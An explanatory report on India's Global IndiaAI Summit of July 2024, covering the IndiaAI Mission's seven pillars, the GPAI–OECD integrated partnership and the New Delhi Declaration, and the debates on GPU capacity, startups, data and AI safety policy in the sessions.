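# The Global IndiaAI Summit in New Delhi, July 2024

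## Before July 2024: why India held the summit and how it was organised

The Global IndiaAI Summit was a conference on artificial intelligence. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) held it on 3 and 4 July 2024 at Bharat Mandapam, a government convention centre in New Delhi. The ministry ran twelve thematic sessions, nearly all open to the public. Most of the public sessions dealt with the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme that the cabinet had approved in March. On the same two days, the ministry hosted closed meetings of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that India chaired that year.

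Most of the record of the summit comes from its organisers, who were not always careful. The header of Digital India's *Global IndiaAI Summit*, a recap on a government website, gives the wrong venue and dates (the India Habitat Centre, 24 to 31 July), though the text beneath it has the right dates.

### The IndiaAI Mission

Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in December 2023 that India would soon launch an AI mission to build up its computing power, according to his official website, PMIndia. The cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion). One article on the government's IndiaAI website gives the budget as $11.2 billion, which is about nine times too high. The government planned to spend the money over five years and work through partnerships with private firms, according to the Press Information Bureau's 7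 March release, *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024). IndiaAI, a division of the state-owned Digital India Corporation, runs the mission.

The Mission has seven parts, which officials call pillars. The first is computing power. The government wanted at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run large AI models, to serve startups and researchers. Another pillar funds foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. These models include multimodal ones, which handle images or sound as well as text.

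The descriptions in the table come from the cabinet's announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*. The last column lists the July session that covered each pillar, according to the official agenda by IndiaAI (2024).

| Pillar | What the cabinet approved | Session at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 10,000 or more GPUs, built with private partners, and a marketplace for AI services and pre-trained models | India's Infrastructure Readiness for AI |
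| Innovation Centre | Indian-made multimodal models, and foundation models for critical sectors | Large Language Models |
| Datasets Platform | A single platform where startups and researchers can get non-personal data | Data Ecosystem |
| Application Development | AI tools for problems that ministries and state departments put forward | Real World AI Solutions |
| FutureSkills | More university courses in AI, and data and AI labs in smaller cities | Empowering Talent through AI Education & Skilling |
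| Startup Financing | Easier access to funding for "deep-tech" AI startups | From Seed to Scale |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Indian tools, self-assessment checklists, guidelines and governance frameworks | Ensuring Safety, Trust, and Governance in the AI Age |

Seven of the twelve sessions have the prefix "IndiaAI" in the agenda, one for each pillar of the Mission. In July the Mission was less than four months old and still largely a plan, so MeitY had a practical reason to gather chipmakers, startups and academics. Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at the ministry, wrote in the organisers' report, published by GPAI (2024), that the summit had brought these groups together to "help develop the best strategies for implementation of the mission". The summit was also a good way to advertise a large new budget.

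### GPAI and India's year as chair

GPAI was launched in 2020 with India as a founding member. By mid-2024 it had 29 members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Its stated purpose is to close the gap between theory and practice in AI by supporting research and applied projects. Ministers from member governments sit on its Ministerial Council, and an Executive Council prepares their decisions. A group of outside experts carries out projects, supported by centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. The secretariat is at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies to which India does not belong.

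GPAI's chair rotates: Japan was lead chair in 2023, with India as its designated successor, and India took over for 2024. India had already hosted GPAI's annual summit on 12 to 14 December 2023, also at Bharat Mandapam, where Modi gave the opening address.

Much of the July programme that did not come from the Mission came from that earlier meeting. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), approved on 13 December, ministers backed India's plan to widen access to computing power, datasets, algorithms and software for AI research. They also made sustainable agriculture a new GPAI priority and undertook to look for new members among low- and middle-income countries. Seven months later, the summit had a session on sharing AI resources (titled "Collaborative AI on Global Partnership"), one on agriculture, and a round table for the Global South, the organisers' term for developing and emerging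 countries. GPAI also convened a session on health. Only the session on AI skills for civil servants had a different origin, in a UNESCO report and the work of India's Capacity Building Commission.

### Why ministers met in the middle of the year

GPAI's ministers normally met about once a year and had last met in December. S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY and its most senior civil servant, acknowledged in the organisers' report that a mid-year AI summit in India was "not a usual occurrence" and attributed it to the speed of change in AI. Plans and papers from the preceding months give more specific reasons.

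The idea of a mid-year meeting began at the December summit as a plan to discuss AI regulation. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, briefed reporters there on the declaration. Jain (2023) wrote in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* that members would spend the next few months drawing up principles and guardrails for AI, and that a "mid-term GPAI sitting" might then discuss them. CyberPeace's *Unanimous Adoption of New Delhi Declaration on AI* describes a more ambitious plan, in which India offered to host a GPAI summit on global governance and to see the framework finished in six months.

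Chandrasekhar was still keeping to that timetable in February 2024. Shinde (2024), in *AI framework needs consultative and cooperative approach*, quoted him promising a mid-year GPAI summit with Global South participation and a draft framework ready for debate by June or July. The summit took place on schedule, but neither the agenda nor the organisers' list of outcomes includes the framework. By July, Jitin Prasada had replaced Chandrasekhar. The closest item on the programme was the panel on India's own approach to safety, trust and governance.

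Meanwhile, GPAI needed a new arrangement for its secretariat. The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members spent 2023 negotiating a replacement but failed to agree on one, so they supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to find a lasting arrangement. The secretariat described these events in a concept note, GPAI(2024)5/REV2, sent to GPAI ministers in the last week of June 2024 (GPAI, 2024).

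At the December summit ministers also welcomed a proposal from the chair for a small working group on GPAI's future. Eighteen members joined it at the start, and it met five times between January and May. On 7 March, as it happens the day on which the Indian cabinet approved the Mission, the group put two options to the Executive Council:

- GPAI could keep its existing structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD.
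- GPAI and the OECD could form a new joint body for AI, which would keep the GPAI name.

The Executive Council chose the OECD option the same day. It asked the working group to preserve GPAI's identity, make room for more countries, keep the new body answerable to its members and keep the experts involved.

That choice was awkward so soon after December, when ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". Under the new plan, GPAI would keep its brand but follow the OECD's rules of procedure, and the OECD's AI budget would provide most of the secretariat's funding. The reasons were largely administrative. One secretariat would replace two overlapping ones, and the annual contribution would fall from 54,000 euros to a proposed 20,000 for members that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget. *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from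 the American think tank Brookings, later argued similarly that GPAI had struggled to find a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission, and that joining the OECD would help with all three.

Because the terms mattered greatly to countries outside the OECD, such as India, the plan put all members on an "equal footing", which GPAI defined as no distinctions between them in any aspect of the partnership's operation. Decisions on its work and on new members would need consensus, and the OECD was making arrangements for citizens of every member country to compete for jobs in the secretariat. The Executive Council approved a draft on 4 June on condition that the secretariat clarify the role of the three expert support centres. One member, not named in the note, then asked for further clarifications, notably on equal footing and control of the budget. The council approved the final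 text on 26 June.

The proposal then went to ministers for approval in writing by 28 June, with silence counting as consent. Ministers could therefore settle the matter five days before they met in New Delhi, where GPAI and the OECD announced the new "integrated partnership". The expiring agreement explains why GPAI needed a decision by the end of June, but not why ministers had to meet in July.

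The note's arrangements for the rest of 2024 suggest a more likely explanation. India had proposed to host an "exceptional" meeting of the Ministerial Council in July, and Serbia, next in line for the chair, would preside over the council's meeting in the last quarter of the year. July was therefore India's chance to lead a ministerial meeting during its own year as chair and to have GPAI's new form announced in New Delhi. The host country bears the cost of a council meeting, so India had to pay for it. With a venue booked and delegations already coming, it made sense to build a national conference around the meeting. No official gave this explanation, but the dates and the programme both support it.

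### What MeitY said the summit was for

MeitY's announcement before the event was more general. ThePrint's *India to host Global India AI Summit 2024 in New Delhi* (2024), a news agency report of 1 July, closely follows the ministry's press release.

For India itself, the ministry also wanted to show that the country could lead in AI, and to spread its benefits in a way that helped the country's social and economic development. It placed the IndiaAI Mission at the centre of the event and went through all seven pillars in detail, including the number of GPUs.

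MeitY's international aims were less specific. It wanted experts from science, industry, civil society, governments and international organisations to exchange knowledge and discuss the main problems in AI. It also spoke of ethical and inclusive growth. As GPAI's lead chair, it would host member countries to advance the partnership's commitment to trustworthy AI.

The ministry set no target for judging the international half of the programme. Chandrasekhar's draft framework would have served as one, but it had been dropped. The domestic half had the Mission's budget and promised number of chips, but the cabinet had set both in March, independently of the summit.

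### Two days at Bharat Mandapam

The summit opened at 9:30 on Wednesday 3 July with an hour-long ceremony in the main auditorium. The programme then split between twelve sessions, which the agenda calls "side events", and invitation-only meetings for GPAI's delegates, who had their own room. The sessions lasted ninety minutes each, with six on each day, and mostly ran two at a time in separate rooms. GPAI's Executive Council met from 11:00 to 13:30 on the first day and its Ministerial Council from 14:30 to 16:30. The second day also included a follow-up to an earlier GPAI workshop on innovation.

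This timetable separated the GPAI meetings from the public sessions more than the publicity suggested. The public sessions on language models and health took place during the Executive Council meeting. The ministers' meeting clashed with the panels on practical applications and on computing infrastructure, the subject of the Mission's first pillar. A delegate who attended both GPAI meetings could get to only the opening ceremony and one late-afternoon session on the first day, and had to wait until the second day for any other public sessions.

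MeitY livestreamed the side events. Its closing statement in *Global IndiaAI Summit concludes* (2024) describes them all as public, but the agenda marks the round table for the Global South "By Invitation only". The ministry also held an exhibition where sixteen startups showed their products.

All the attendance figures come from the organisers. They counted over 1,000 people on the first day, and by the end 2,000 in person and more than 10,000 online. Their later report added that every session was full and that many people stood. The in-person total is the same across versions of the closing statement, but the online figure looks uncertain. FinTech BizNews' *INDIAai Mission* (2024), one of those versions, gives "around 9,000" virtual participants in its opening paragraph and more than 10,000 a few lines later. Its headline combines the in-person and online audiences into "12,000 global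 AI experts and practitioners", with delegates from 50 countries, and so seems to count everyone who watched online as an expert or practitioner. The organisers did not explain whether a person who watched three sessions was counted once or three times.

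## 3 July: the opening speeches and the meeting of GPAI ministers

Seven people spoke at the opening ceremony: two Indian ministers, two Indian civil servants, a Japanese vice-minister, the head of an industry body and an executive from OpenAI. Newspapers quoted several of them at length, but the organisers' report, published by GPAI, condenses each speech into a paragraph and leaves out some of the most specific promises.

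### Vaishnaw's platform, chips and launch date

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for electronics and IT, gave the speech that got most of the press coverage. He said India would approach AI as it had digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared, state-backed digital systems on which others build services. The best-known Indian examples are the Aadhaar identity system and UPI payments. Mishra (2024), in *India will follow a DPI-like approach for artificial intelligence*, quoted him promising public money for a platform with computing power, high-quality datasets, common protocols and a common framework, "technical as well as legal". Startups, academics and entrepreneurs would use it to build applications for fields such as farming, medicine and education.

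Vaishnaw's reason was that modern technology was getting expensive and, in many places, ending up "in the hands of the few". "The few" included governments as well as big technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *India may start procuring AI GPUS in next two-three months* (2024).

Most of the platform's parts were already in the plan the cabinet approved in March. The comparison with DPI is also imperfect, because a payments system can serve an extra user at almost no cost, but a GPU training one startup's model is unavailable to everyone else. Someone therefore has to ration the chips or set a price for them, and in the published quotations Vaishnaw did not explain how the government would do this.

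The minister repeated the Mission's target of buying 10,000 or more GPUs in partnership with private firms. He said the government would launch the Mission in the next two to three months, which meant by early October at the latest. *‘We will launch India AI mission’* (D'Cruze, 2024) quoted a vaguer promise, "in the coming few months". The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *India to Procure AI GPUs Within 2-3 Months* (2024) gave the two to three months as a deadline for buying the chips, but the minister's words in the article set a date only for the launch. It was unclear what a launch would consist of, since the Mission already had cabinet approval and a budget.

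The organisers' summary of the speech and the ministry's release of the same day, reprinted as 5 Dariya News' *Two days’ Global INDIAai Summit 2024 kickstarted today at New Delhi* (2024), both omit the GPUs and the launch date. The omission of the GPUs may mean little, as MeitY had used the same figure in its publicity before the summit, but the launch date was new.

Vaishnaw spent a good part of the speech on risk. He said the general election India had just held had shown how dangerous disinformation and fake news could be. D'Cruze quotes him as saying that AI multiplies this threat, while The Indian Express quotes him as saying that AI had multiplied it during the election, which is a stronger claim. Neither article includes an example. The organisers summarised the whole passage as a remark that AI can threaten "democratic communities".

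Vaishnaw cited a law in the European Union, an executive order in the United States and a new body at the United Nations, and said countries had to work out together "what limits we need to pose on the technology". The Global South, he added, wanted "at least some common basic principles". This was much less than the draft framework that his former deputy Chandrasekhar had promised for the middle of the year. In the press reports, Vaishnaw named no particular limit and announced no Indian law.

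### Prasada, Krishnan and Singh

Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, gave a more promotional speech. He said the Mission aimed to "make AI in India and AI work for India", and he wanted joint work on problems in health care, agriculture and education. He said other countries were already asking to copy India's DPI, and he expected the same for its AI products. As evidence of India's strength, he cited its investment in startups and its top ranking for "AI skill penetration", a measure of how common AI skills are among a country's workers. A skilled workforce helps make AI work for India, but building AI there would also require the chips and data that the Mission had yet to provide.

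S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, argued that AI could reach India's whole population only through a "multi-stakeholder" approach, in which government works with companies, researchers and civil society. He wanted the benefits to go to the community at large and said it was critical to prevent harm to users "in all scenarios". He returned to preventing harm in his keynote at the safety panel that evening. He also linked AI to Viksit Bharat ("developed India"), the government's goal for 2047, the centenary of independence.

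Inc42's *India Will Engage Startups For AI-Centric Digital Public Infrastructure* (2024) reports that Krishnan called for work with other countries on the right frameworks for AI. It also credits him with remarks about AI "reducing the cost of intelligence" and helping developers write code. The OpenAI executive almost certainly made those remarks, since an IndiaAI (2024) article on the opening attributes them to him and they make more sense from a company that sells coding tools. Inc42's passage also praises the Mission as an example to the world of public investment in AI. That praise probably came from OpenAI too, which would make it a guest's compliment rather than a civil servant's assessment of his own programme.

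Abhishek Singh, the additional secretary, welcomed the guests and introduced the seven pillars. He also said India was working with GPAI's members, the OECD and the Global South on a vision for GPAI's future. The plan for GPAI's future had already gone to ministers for approval.

### The guests from Japan, NASSCOM and OpenAI

Hiroshi Yoshida, a vice-minister at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, backed India's emphasis on the Global South during its year as chair. He also promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative on advanced AI that the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023, and said the work had to extend beyond the G7. The Friends Group, for countries that support the process, had grown to 53 members, and India was among the first to join.

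Debjani Ghosh, president of NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's main body, was the most sceptical speaker. She accepted that AI could transform economies, but said it had attracted enormous investment with no clear return yet. IndiaAI quoted her describing a move from "the peak of AI hype to a much more sobering reality", in which companies and countries were starting to ask what problem AI would solve for them. In the organisers' report, which is milder, she speaks of reconciling investment with returns and warns against treating AI as a "magic bullet". Both accounts include her line that people should put AI in the human loop, not humans in the AI loop.

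Srinivas Narayanan, a vice president at OpenAI, ran the engineering team behind ChatGPT and the company's tools for developers. He offered to support the Mission, particularly its application development pillar. OpenAI was "ready to help in any possible way", he said, "whether providing access to models or more". IndiaAI (2024) calls this a commitment in a separate article on his speech, but the quoted remarks include no sum of money, amount of access or date.

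The choice of pillar suited OpenAI because developers who build applications on its models are its customers, whereas the Mission's Innovation Centre was meant to produce Indian models that might compete with OpenAI's. Most of Narayanan's examples were such customers. Digital Green had built a chatbot on GPT-4 that advises farmers in many languages, and the tutoring company Physics Wallah was using OpenAI's products to prepare students for exams. He separately praised Bhashini, the government's language service, although the organisers' summary lists it with the others.

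Narayanan ended his speech with AI safety. He spoke of aligning AI with human values, said the world would need new institutions to set common norms, and urged the Indian government to take part in the discussion of AI safety research. The organisers' summary includes the offer of partnership and the examples but omits these remarks.

### The ministers' meeting and the declaration

The Ministerial Council met that afternoon, with an option to join online. Prasada chaired. Yoshida spoke for Japan, the outgoing chair, and science minister Jelena Begović spoke for Serbia, the incoming chair. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, and Tawfik Jelassi, an assistant director-general of UNESCO, also attended, according to the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024).

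There is little public information on what ministers said to each other. The OECD's list of ministerial statements, *GPAI Declarations*, links to a summary record of the council's next meeting, in Belgrade in December 2024, but only to the declaration for July. One participant's account comes from NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts GPAI's new Tokyo centre. *Participation in GPAI Mid-year Summit and Global IndiaAI Summit 2024* (2024) reports that Yuko Harayama, the centre's head, introduced it to members and asked the older centres in Paris and Montreal for their cooperation. Officials from member countries welcomed the new centre.

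The meeting produced the 2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration, a nineteen-point statement (GPAI, 2024). In the second point, ministers acknowledged the risks of AI, "particularly advanced AI systems". They listed concerns about safety, security, malicious use, misinformation, discriminatory bias, a lack of transparency and fairness, an uneven playing field, and risks to intellectual property and personal data. They also named threats to human rights, children's wellbeing, the environment and democratic values, along with wider digital divides and changes to work.

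The list of risks is broad enough to include any government's own concern, which probably helped ministers agree on it. They did not rank the risks, define an advanced system, or agree on any measure specific to such systems.

The ministers were similarly cautious about the two international summits on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. A single point on GPAI's links with other forums mentions "promoting synergies" with both summits, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and the summit that France was to hold in 2025. The ministers adopted no commitments from Bletchley or Seoul, though some had already done so elsewhere. Australia, for example, had signed both summits' declarations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

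Three of the declaration's nineteen points state in some form that all members are on an equal footing, which is more attention than any single risk receives. The declaration also contains an open invitation to other countries to join, whether or not they belong to the OECD or GPAI.

### How the integrated partnership would work

Ministers left the details to the concept note, which they attached as an annex. The table summarises the structure that GPAI set out there.

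| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members, with senior representatives of outside groups | Normally meets once a year, gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Plenary | All members, with outside groups as observers | Meets at least twice a year and decides on the work programme, new members and publications |
| Steering Group | Interested members, outside groups, the three expert support centres and the heads of the expert working groups | Prepares proposals, perhaps monthly, but cannot take decisions |
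| Expert community | Specialists whom members nominate or the secretariat invites | Gives advice and works on projects |

Outside groups from business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community could contribute to discussions in the Plenary, but only governments could make decisions.

The expert community would merge two existing networks. GPAI's Multistakeholder Expert Group had working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD's network, ONE AI, had six, on subjects that included AI incidents, risk and accountability, and computing and climate. Under GPAI's old rules, which IndiaAI explained on the summit's website, each member could nominate up to three experts, and individuals could also put themselves forward. The concept note has no such route. It allows the secretariat to invite people to improve the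 balance of disciplines, regions and gender, and it sets no limit on how long they may serve.

Governments would also control the use of GPAI's name, which a report could carry only once the Plenary had approved the text. Experts could work outside the official programme under a separate, affiliated brand after giving members three weeks to comment, but the partnership would not fund the work. The declaration's promise to strengthen GPAI's "multistakeholder nature" therefore meant more contact between experts and officials, but not much independence for the experts.

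Equal footing also had a limit, because "no distinctions" was true only within the partnership itself. Members would approve the partnership's budget together, but that budget would ultimately form part of the OECD's own, which OECD members adopt. India would have the same say as France inside the partnership but no vote in the OECD. The difference might never matter in practice, and the lower fee gave India little reason to complain about money.

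For the rest of 2024, India was to co-chair the Plenary with Slovakia, which led the OECD's working party on AI governance. The Plenary would hold its first official meeting in the autumn, after the expert groups resumed work in September.

### From 29 members to 44 countries

The OECD (2024) announced that the partnership would begin with 44 countries on six continents. These were the OECD's 38 members and the six GPAI countries outside it: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The total excludes the European Union, which is one of GPAI's 29 members but not a country.

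The increase did not advance India's promise to bring in poorer countries. GPAI already included 28 countries, 22 of them OECD members, and the merger added only the OECD's other 16 members. The share of countries from outside the OECD fell from more than a fifth to about a seventh. More countries from the Global South could join only later, through new applications, each of which needed the agreement of all members and a commitment to the OECD's principles on AI.

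### When members agreed

According to official accounts, GPAI members agreed on its future in New Delhi. The Press Information Bureau announced on the evening of 3 July that members had reached a consensus "after extensive discussions and deliberations". Vaishnaw later wrote in the organisers' report that all participants had reached it "At the Summit". A report by the news agency PTI, published within two hours of the release and carried by Rediff Money as *GPAI Reaches Consensus on Future Vision* (2024), closely follows the government's text and so does little to confirm the claim.

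The dates suggest that members agreed on at least the partnership itself before the summit. GPAI requested written approval in June and counted silence as consent, so the design was already approved when the summit began unless a minister had raised a concern by 28 June. NICT, whose staff attended the meetings, wrote that India held the summit "following the agreement" on integration. Ministers used the word "announce" in the declaration, and GPAI's members used it again in their Belgrade declaration that December (GPAI, 2024). A later statement by the partnership's co-chairs was closer to the Indian version, describing the partnership as "forged" in New Delhi (GPAI, 2026).

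Some evidence fits the official account better. Australia's department wrote that Australia had supported the partnership's creation "at that meeting", and Singh spoke of GPAI's future as a work in progress in his opening speech. But both remarks could also fit a meeting where ministers formally backed something they had already accepted. The declaration was a separate document from the concept note, so ministers may still have been settling its wording that day.

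The ministers are unlikely to have written much of the declaration at the meeting. The agenda gave the council two hours, while its December 2023 meeting took four and a half, according to Chandrasekhar in Rediff Money's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). All nineteen points were in the government's release by 8:32 that evening. Most plausibly, members approved the design in June, officials drafted most of the declaration before the summit, and ministers endorsed both in New Delhi. The published documents do not establish whether any minister replied to the June request, whether the deadline held, or whether anyone asked for changes at the meeting.

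The EU formally approved the declaration and the concept note weeks after the meeting. The request for it to endorse them is dated 4 July, the summit's second day (Austrian Parliament, *Information to the Council and request to endorse*, 2024). Its member states voted in writing between 24 and 26 July, all in favour, and the Council's notice of the result describes both texts as non-binding (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2024). Had the EU not responded by the June deadline, GPAI would have counted it as agreeing to a plan on which its governments had not yet voted. The delay was not a sign of dissent. The EU also approved the Belgrade declaration about two weeks after ministers had met, according to a notice of 19 December (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2024).

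## 3 and 4 July: the twelve sessions and the delegates from the Global South

Seven of the summit's twelve side events matched the pillars of the IndiaAI Mission. In the table, the days and titles come from IndiaAI's agenda, and the keynote speakers' names come from the organisers' report, which GPAI published.

| Day | Session | Pillar | Keynote speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Large Language Models | Innovation Centre | Srinivas Narayanan, OpenAI |
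| 3 July | GPAI Convening on Global Health and AI | None (health) | Karthik Adapa, World Health Organization (WHO) |
| 3 July | Real World AI Solutions | Application Development | Jayesh Ranjan, Telangana state government; Sanket Bhondve, MeitY |
| 3 July | India's Infrastructure Readiness for AI | Compute Capacity | Thomas Zacharia, AMD |
| 3 July | Ensuring Safety, Trust, and Governance in the AI Age | Safe & Trusted AI | S. Krishnan, MeitY |
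| 3 July | Collaborative AI on Global Partnership (CAIGP) | None (sharing AI resources) | Rohit Rathish, foreign ministry |
| 4 July | Empowering Talent through AI Education & Skilling | FutureSkills | T. G. Sitharam, technical education regulator |
| 4 July | AI for Global Good: Empowering the Global South | None (Global South) | S. Krishnan, MeitY |
| 4 July | From Seed to Scale | Startup Financing | Amitabh Kant, India's G20 negotiator |
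| 4 July | Data Ecosystem | Datasets Platform | Saurabh Garg, statistics ministry |
| 4 July | AI Competency Framework for Public Sector | None (public servants' skills) | S. N. Tripathi, Indian Institute of Public Administration |
| 4 July | Sustainable Agriculture | None (agriculture) | Rajeev Chawla, agriculture ministry; Inma Martinez, GPAI |

Indian officials or heads of public bodies gave or shared the keynote in nine sessions. The other three keynotes came from OpenAI, the WHO and the American chipmaker AMD.

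### The organisers' report and its errors

The organisers' report is the fullest account of the sessions, but its short paraphrases rarely show one speaker answering another.

The organisers also repeated the computing panel's list of topics, such as sovereignty, compliance, cheaper GPU services and India's PARAM supercomputers, almost unchanged in their summaries of the safety panel and the CAIGP session. Yet none of the paragraphs on individual speakers at the safety panel mentions a GPU or a supercomputer. The mistake dates from the first day, 3 July, when the ministry's release put the list under all three sessions. India Education Diary reprinted that release. OpenGov Asia's *Shaping the Future* (2024) rewrites much of the release but keeps the list only under computing, where it belongs.

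Smaller errors suggest that someone typed up speeches without checking them. A ministry official appears to have discussed India's "43A FDI rules", which would concern foreign direct investment, but he almost certainly meant the SPDI rules on sensitive personal data.

IndiaAI's *Ensuring Safety, Trust, and Governance in the Age of AI* includes some direct quotations from the safety panel, but some of its sentences are nearly identical to those in the organisers' report, so it is not an independent check. It also wrongly describes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as "legally binding". Journalists' articles are better evidence where they quote speakers directly.

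### Would 10,000 GPUs be enough?

Twelve people sat on the ninety-minute computing panel. At least seven worked for companies that sell chips, servers or cloud computing, including AMD, Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. Unsurprisingly, the panel wanted India to have more computing power.

The most direct challenge to the government's target of 10,000 GPUs came from Sambit Sahu of Krutrim, an Indian AI company linked to the ride-hailing firm Ola. Gupta (2024), in *India's Future AI Game Plan*, quoted him saying that training a trillion-parameter model like GPT-4 takes "around 25,000 GPUs for three months". The organisers' version instead says that GPT-4o "managed to hire" the GPUs. On Sahu's figures, training one such model would occupy all 10,000 GPUs for seven and a half months, if they were of a similar type.

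Sahu wanted India to design its own GPUs and avoid the margins that Western companies charge. He pointed out that a fifth of the world's semiconductor workforce is in India. But a new chip would take years to design and manufacture, and the Mission had only five years. Gaurav Aggarwal of Reliance Jio, a telecoms company, treated 10,000 GPUs as a minimum and wanted to scale up for the whole country.

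In May, the panel's moderator, Amlan Mohanty of the think tank Carnegie India, had noted in *Compute for India* (Mohanty, 2024) that the target was conservative compared with the plans of single companies. Meta, for example, expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by 2025. But he also reported doubts about demand, on which nobody had reliable data. Most Indian startups seemed to be running AI models rather than training them, which takes much less computing power, and some people suspected that India's existing supercomputers were underused.

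Whether 10,000 GPUs would be enough depended on what India wanted them for. They could support many startups running or adapting existing models, but only a few attempts to train a very large model, and the Mission promised to help with both kinds of work.

Sunil Gupta, chief executive of the data centre company Yotta, was more worried about price. He said GPUs were scarce and expensive in India, which held back the AI companies that would otherwise create a market for them, and that someone had to break the cycle by investing first. He considered $2.5 an hour affordable for most funded startups, but thought that newer startups, students and researchers might need help. He wanted the government to pay any subsidy directly to users, which would benefit both Yotta and its competitors.

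Abhishek Singh described a similar plan at the startup session the next day. Mishra, in *Govt to use 50% of India AI mission funds for GPU procurement*, quoted him as saying the ministry had "almost 5,000 crore earmarked for providing more than 10,000 GPUs". Despite the headline, Singh said the government would not buy the chips. Private companies would invest in them, and the government would pay part of users' charges. Users could choose Nvidia's H100, Intel's Gaudi 2 or ordinary processors, and officials would check that nobody resold subsidised time. The organisers' report gives the amount but omits this explanation.

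The published accounts do not compare Singh's budget with Gupta's price. Singh's Rs 5,000 crore for 10,000 GPUs comes to Rs 50 lakh, or 5 million rupees, per GPU. At about Rs 83 to the dollar, Gupta's $2.5 an hour is a little over Rs 200, so Rs 50 lakh would pay for some 24,000 hours, or about two years and nine months of continuous use.

If the government instead subsidised half the price, the money would cover about 48,000 hours per GPU, slightly more than the Mission's full five years. This assumes that Gupta's price was for one GPU and would stay the same. Using Mohanty's more exact figure for the computing budget, Rs 4,568 crore, lowers each result by about a tenth. By February 2026 the Mission was offering GPUs at Rs 65 an hour (PIB, 2026). That is less than a third of Gupta's price, but it is presumably the price after the subsidy.

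### Startups, languages, data and skills

Kant told the startup session that the government had set aside Rs 2,000 crore of the Mission's budget for deep-tech startups. Together with Singh's figure for computing, that is about two-thirds of the Mission's budget. The moderator, Chandra Srikanth of the news site Moneycontrol, raised a common complaint that Indian investors avoid risky AI companies. Rajan Anandan of the venture capital firm Peak XV replied that his firm had made more than 25 AI investments in the past year, and argued that India could start late and still lead, as it had in digital payments. Products from the sixteen startups at the exhibition included software for detecting tuberculosis, drones for tracking highway construction and "artificial humans" for serving restaurant customers.

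At the language model session, the speakers largely agreed that one model could not serve India. Mohit Sewak of Nvidia said the country had 22 constitutionally recognised languages and about 10,500 dialects. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher, said current models portrayed Indian culture from an outsider's perspective and sometimes produced stereotyped images. She doubted that anyone could build a system free of bias, because people do not agree on what bias is. Ganesh Ramakrishnan of IIT Bombay wanted more work on algorithms that learn from sparse data, which would help with languages that have little written material online.

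In the data session, Gaurav Godhwani of CivicDataLab, a group that works with public data, said Indian datasets were hard to find, poorly standardised and often out of date. Kavita Bhatia, IndiaAI's chief operating officer, said the Mission's datasets platform would open first to researchers and academics training Indian models. The cabinet had also promised it to startups, but she gave no date for their access in the official summary.

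Speakers on practical applications found that a working model was not enough on its own. Alpan Raval of Wadhwani AI, a non-profit institute, described software that identifies places where health programmes are missing tuberculosis patients. He said health workers could be slow to act on the patients it flagged, and would probably remain so until official guidelines included such steps. Amrita Mahale of ARMMAN, a maternal health charity, described a better test than most, which compared women whom an AI model had selected for calls with a group called in a fixed rotation and another that got only standard care. The organisers did not include the results.

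Participants in the skills session called for countries to recognise each other's AI certificates. One speaker said a tenth of India's 3.6 million government officials had completed an introductory course on emerging technology, though this is weak evidence that they can use AI well.

### The safety panel

Krishnan opened the safety panel with a speech about fear of new technology. *AI Fears vs. Opportunities*, a PTI report published by Rediff, paraphrases him as saying that the risks of AI are "much more exaggerated on the western side of the world". He may have been thinking mainly of jobs. In the organisers' milder version, he said that job losses are possible "especially in the Western world".

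Krishnan argued that companies can get AI systems adapted and applications built more cheaply in India than elsewhere, so AI could replace some Indian jobs with better-paid ones. That is plausible for software engineers but much less so for people whose work AI would automate and who could not do the new jobs. Bhondve, a joint secretary in Krishnan's ministry, had been less confident that afternoon, when he warned about job displacement in a country that already had many unemployed people.

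Krishnan also compared AI with nuclear technology, citing the film *Oppenheimer*. He said countries had eventually adopted nuclear technology with guidelines, treaties and conventions, so that it could be "used and not unleashed". It was an odd example for an Indian official, because India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the published accounts, he does not suggest what an AI treaty would restrict or how anyone would enforce it.

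He took misinformation, impersonation and invasion of privacy more seriously. He said the world might have to live with these harms, but that they were a greater danger in democracies, where people need accurate information to make choices. He wanted guardrails, "regulations of some form" and a way to identify reliable information.

The panellists had more specific proposals:

- **Balaraman Ravindran**, who heads a centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras, wanted strict rules in some sectors and looser ones in others. A system that is right 80% of the time may still fail on the cases that matter most, so health care needs stronger guarantees. He also wanted explanations that a villager with little schooling could understand.
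- **Urvashi Aneja**, director of the research group Digital Futures Lab, proposed mandatory "data cards", which would tell users about an AI product much as a nutrition label does for food. She also wanted certification for each sector and consultation with the people AI affects. Good regulation, in her view, can create markets for useful products, as it did for electric vehicles.
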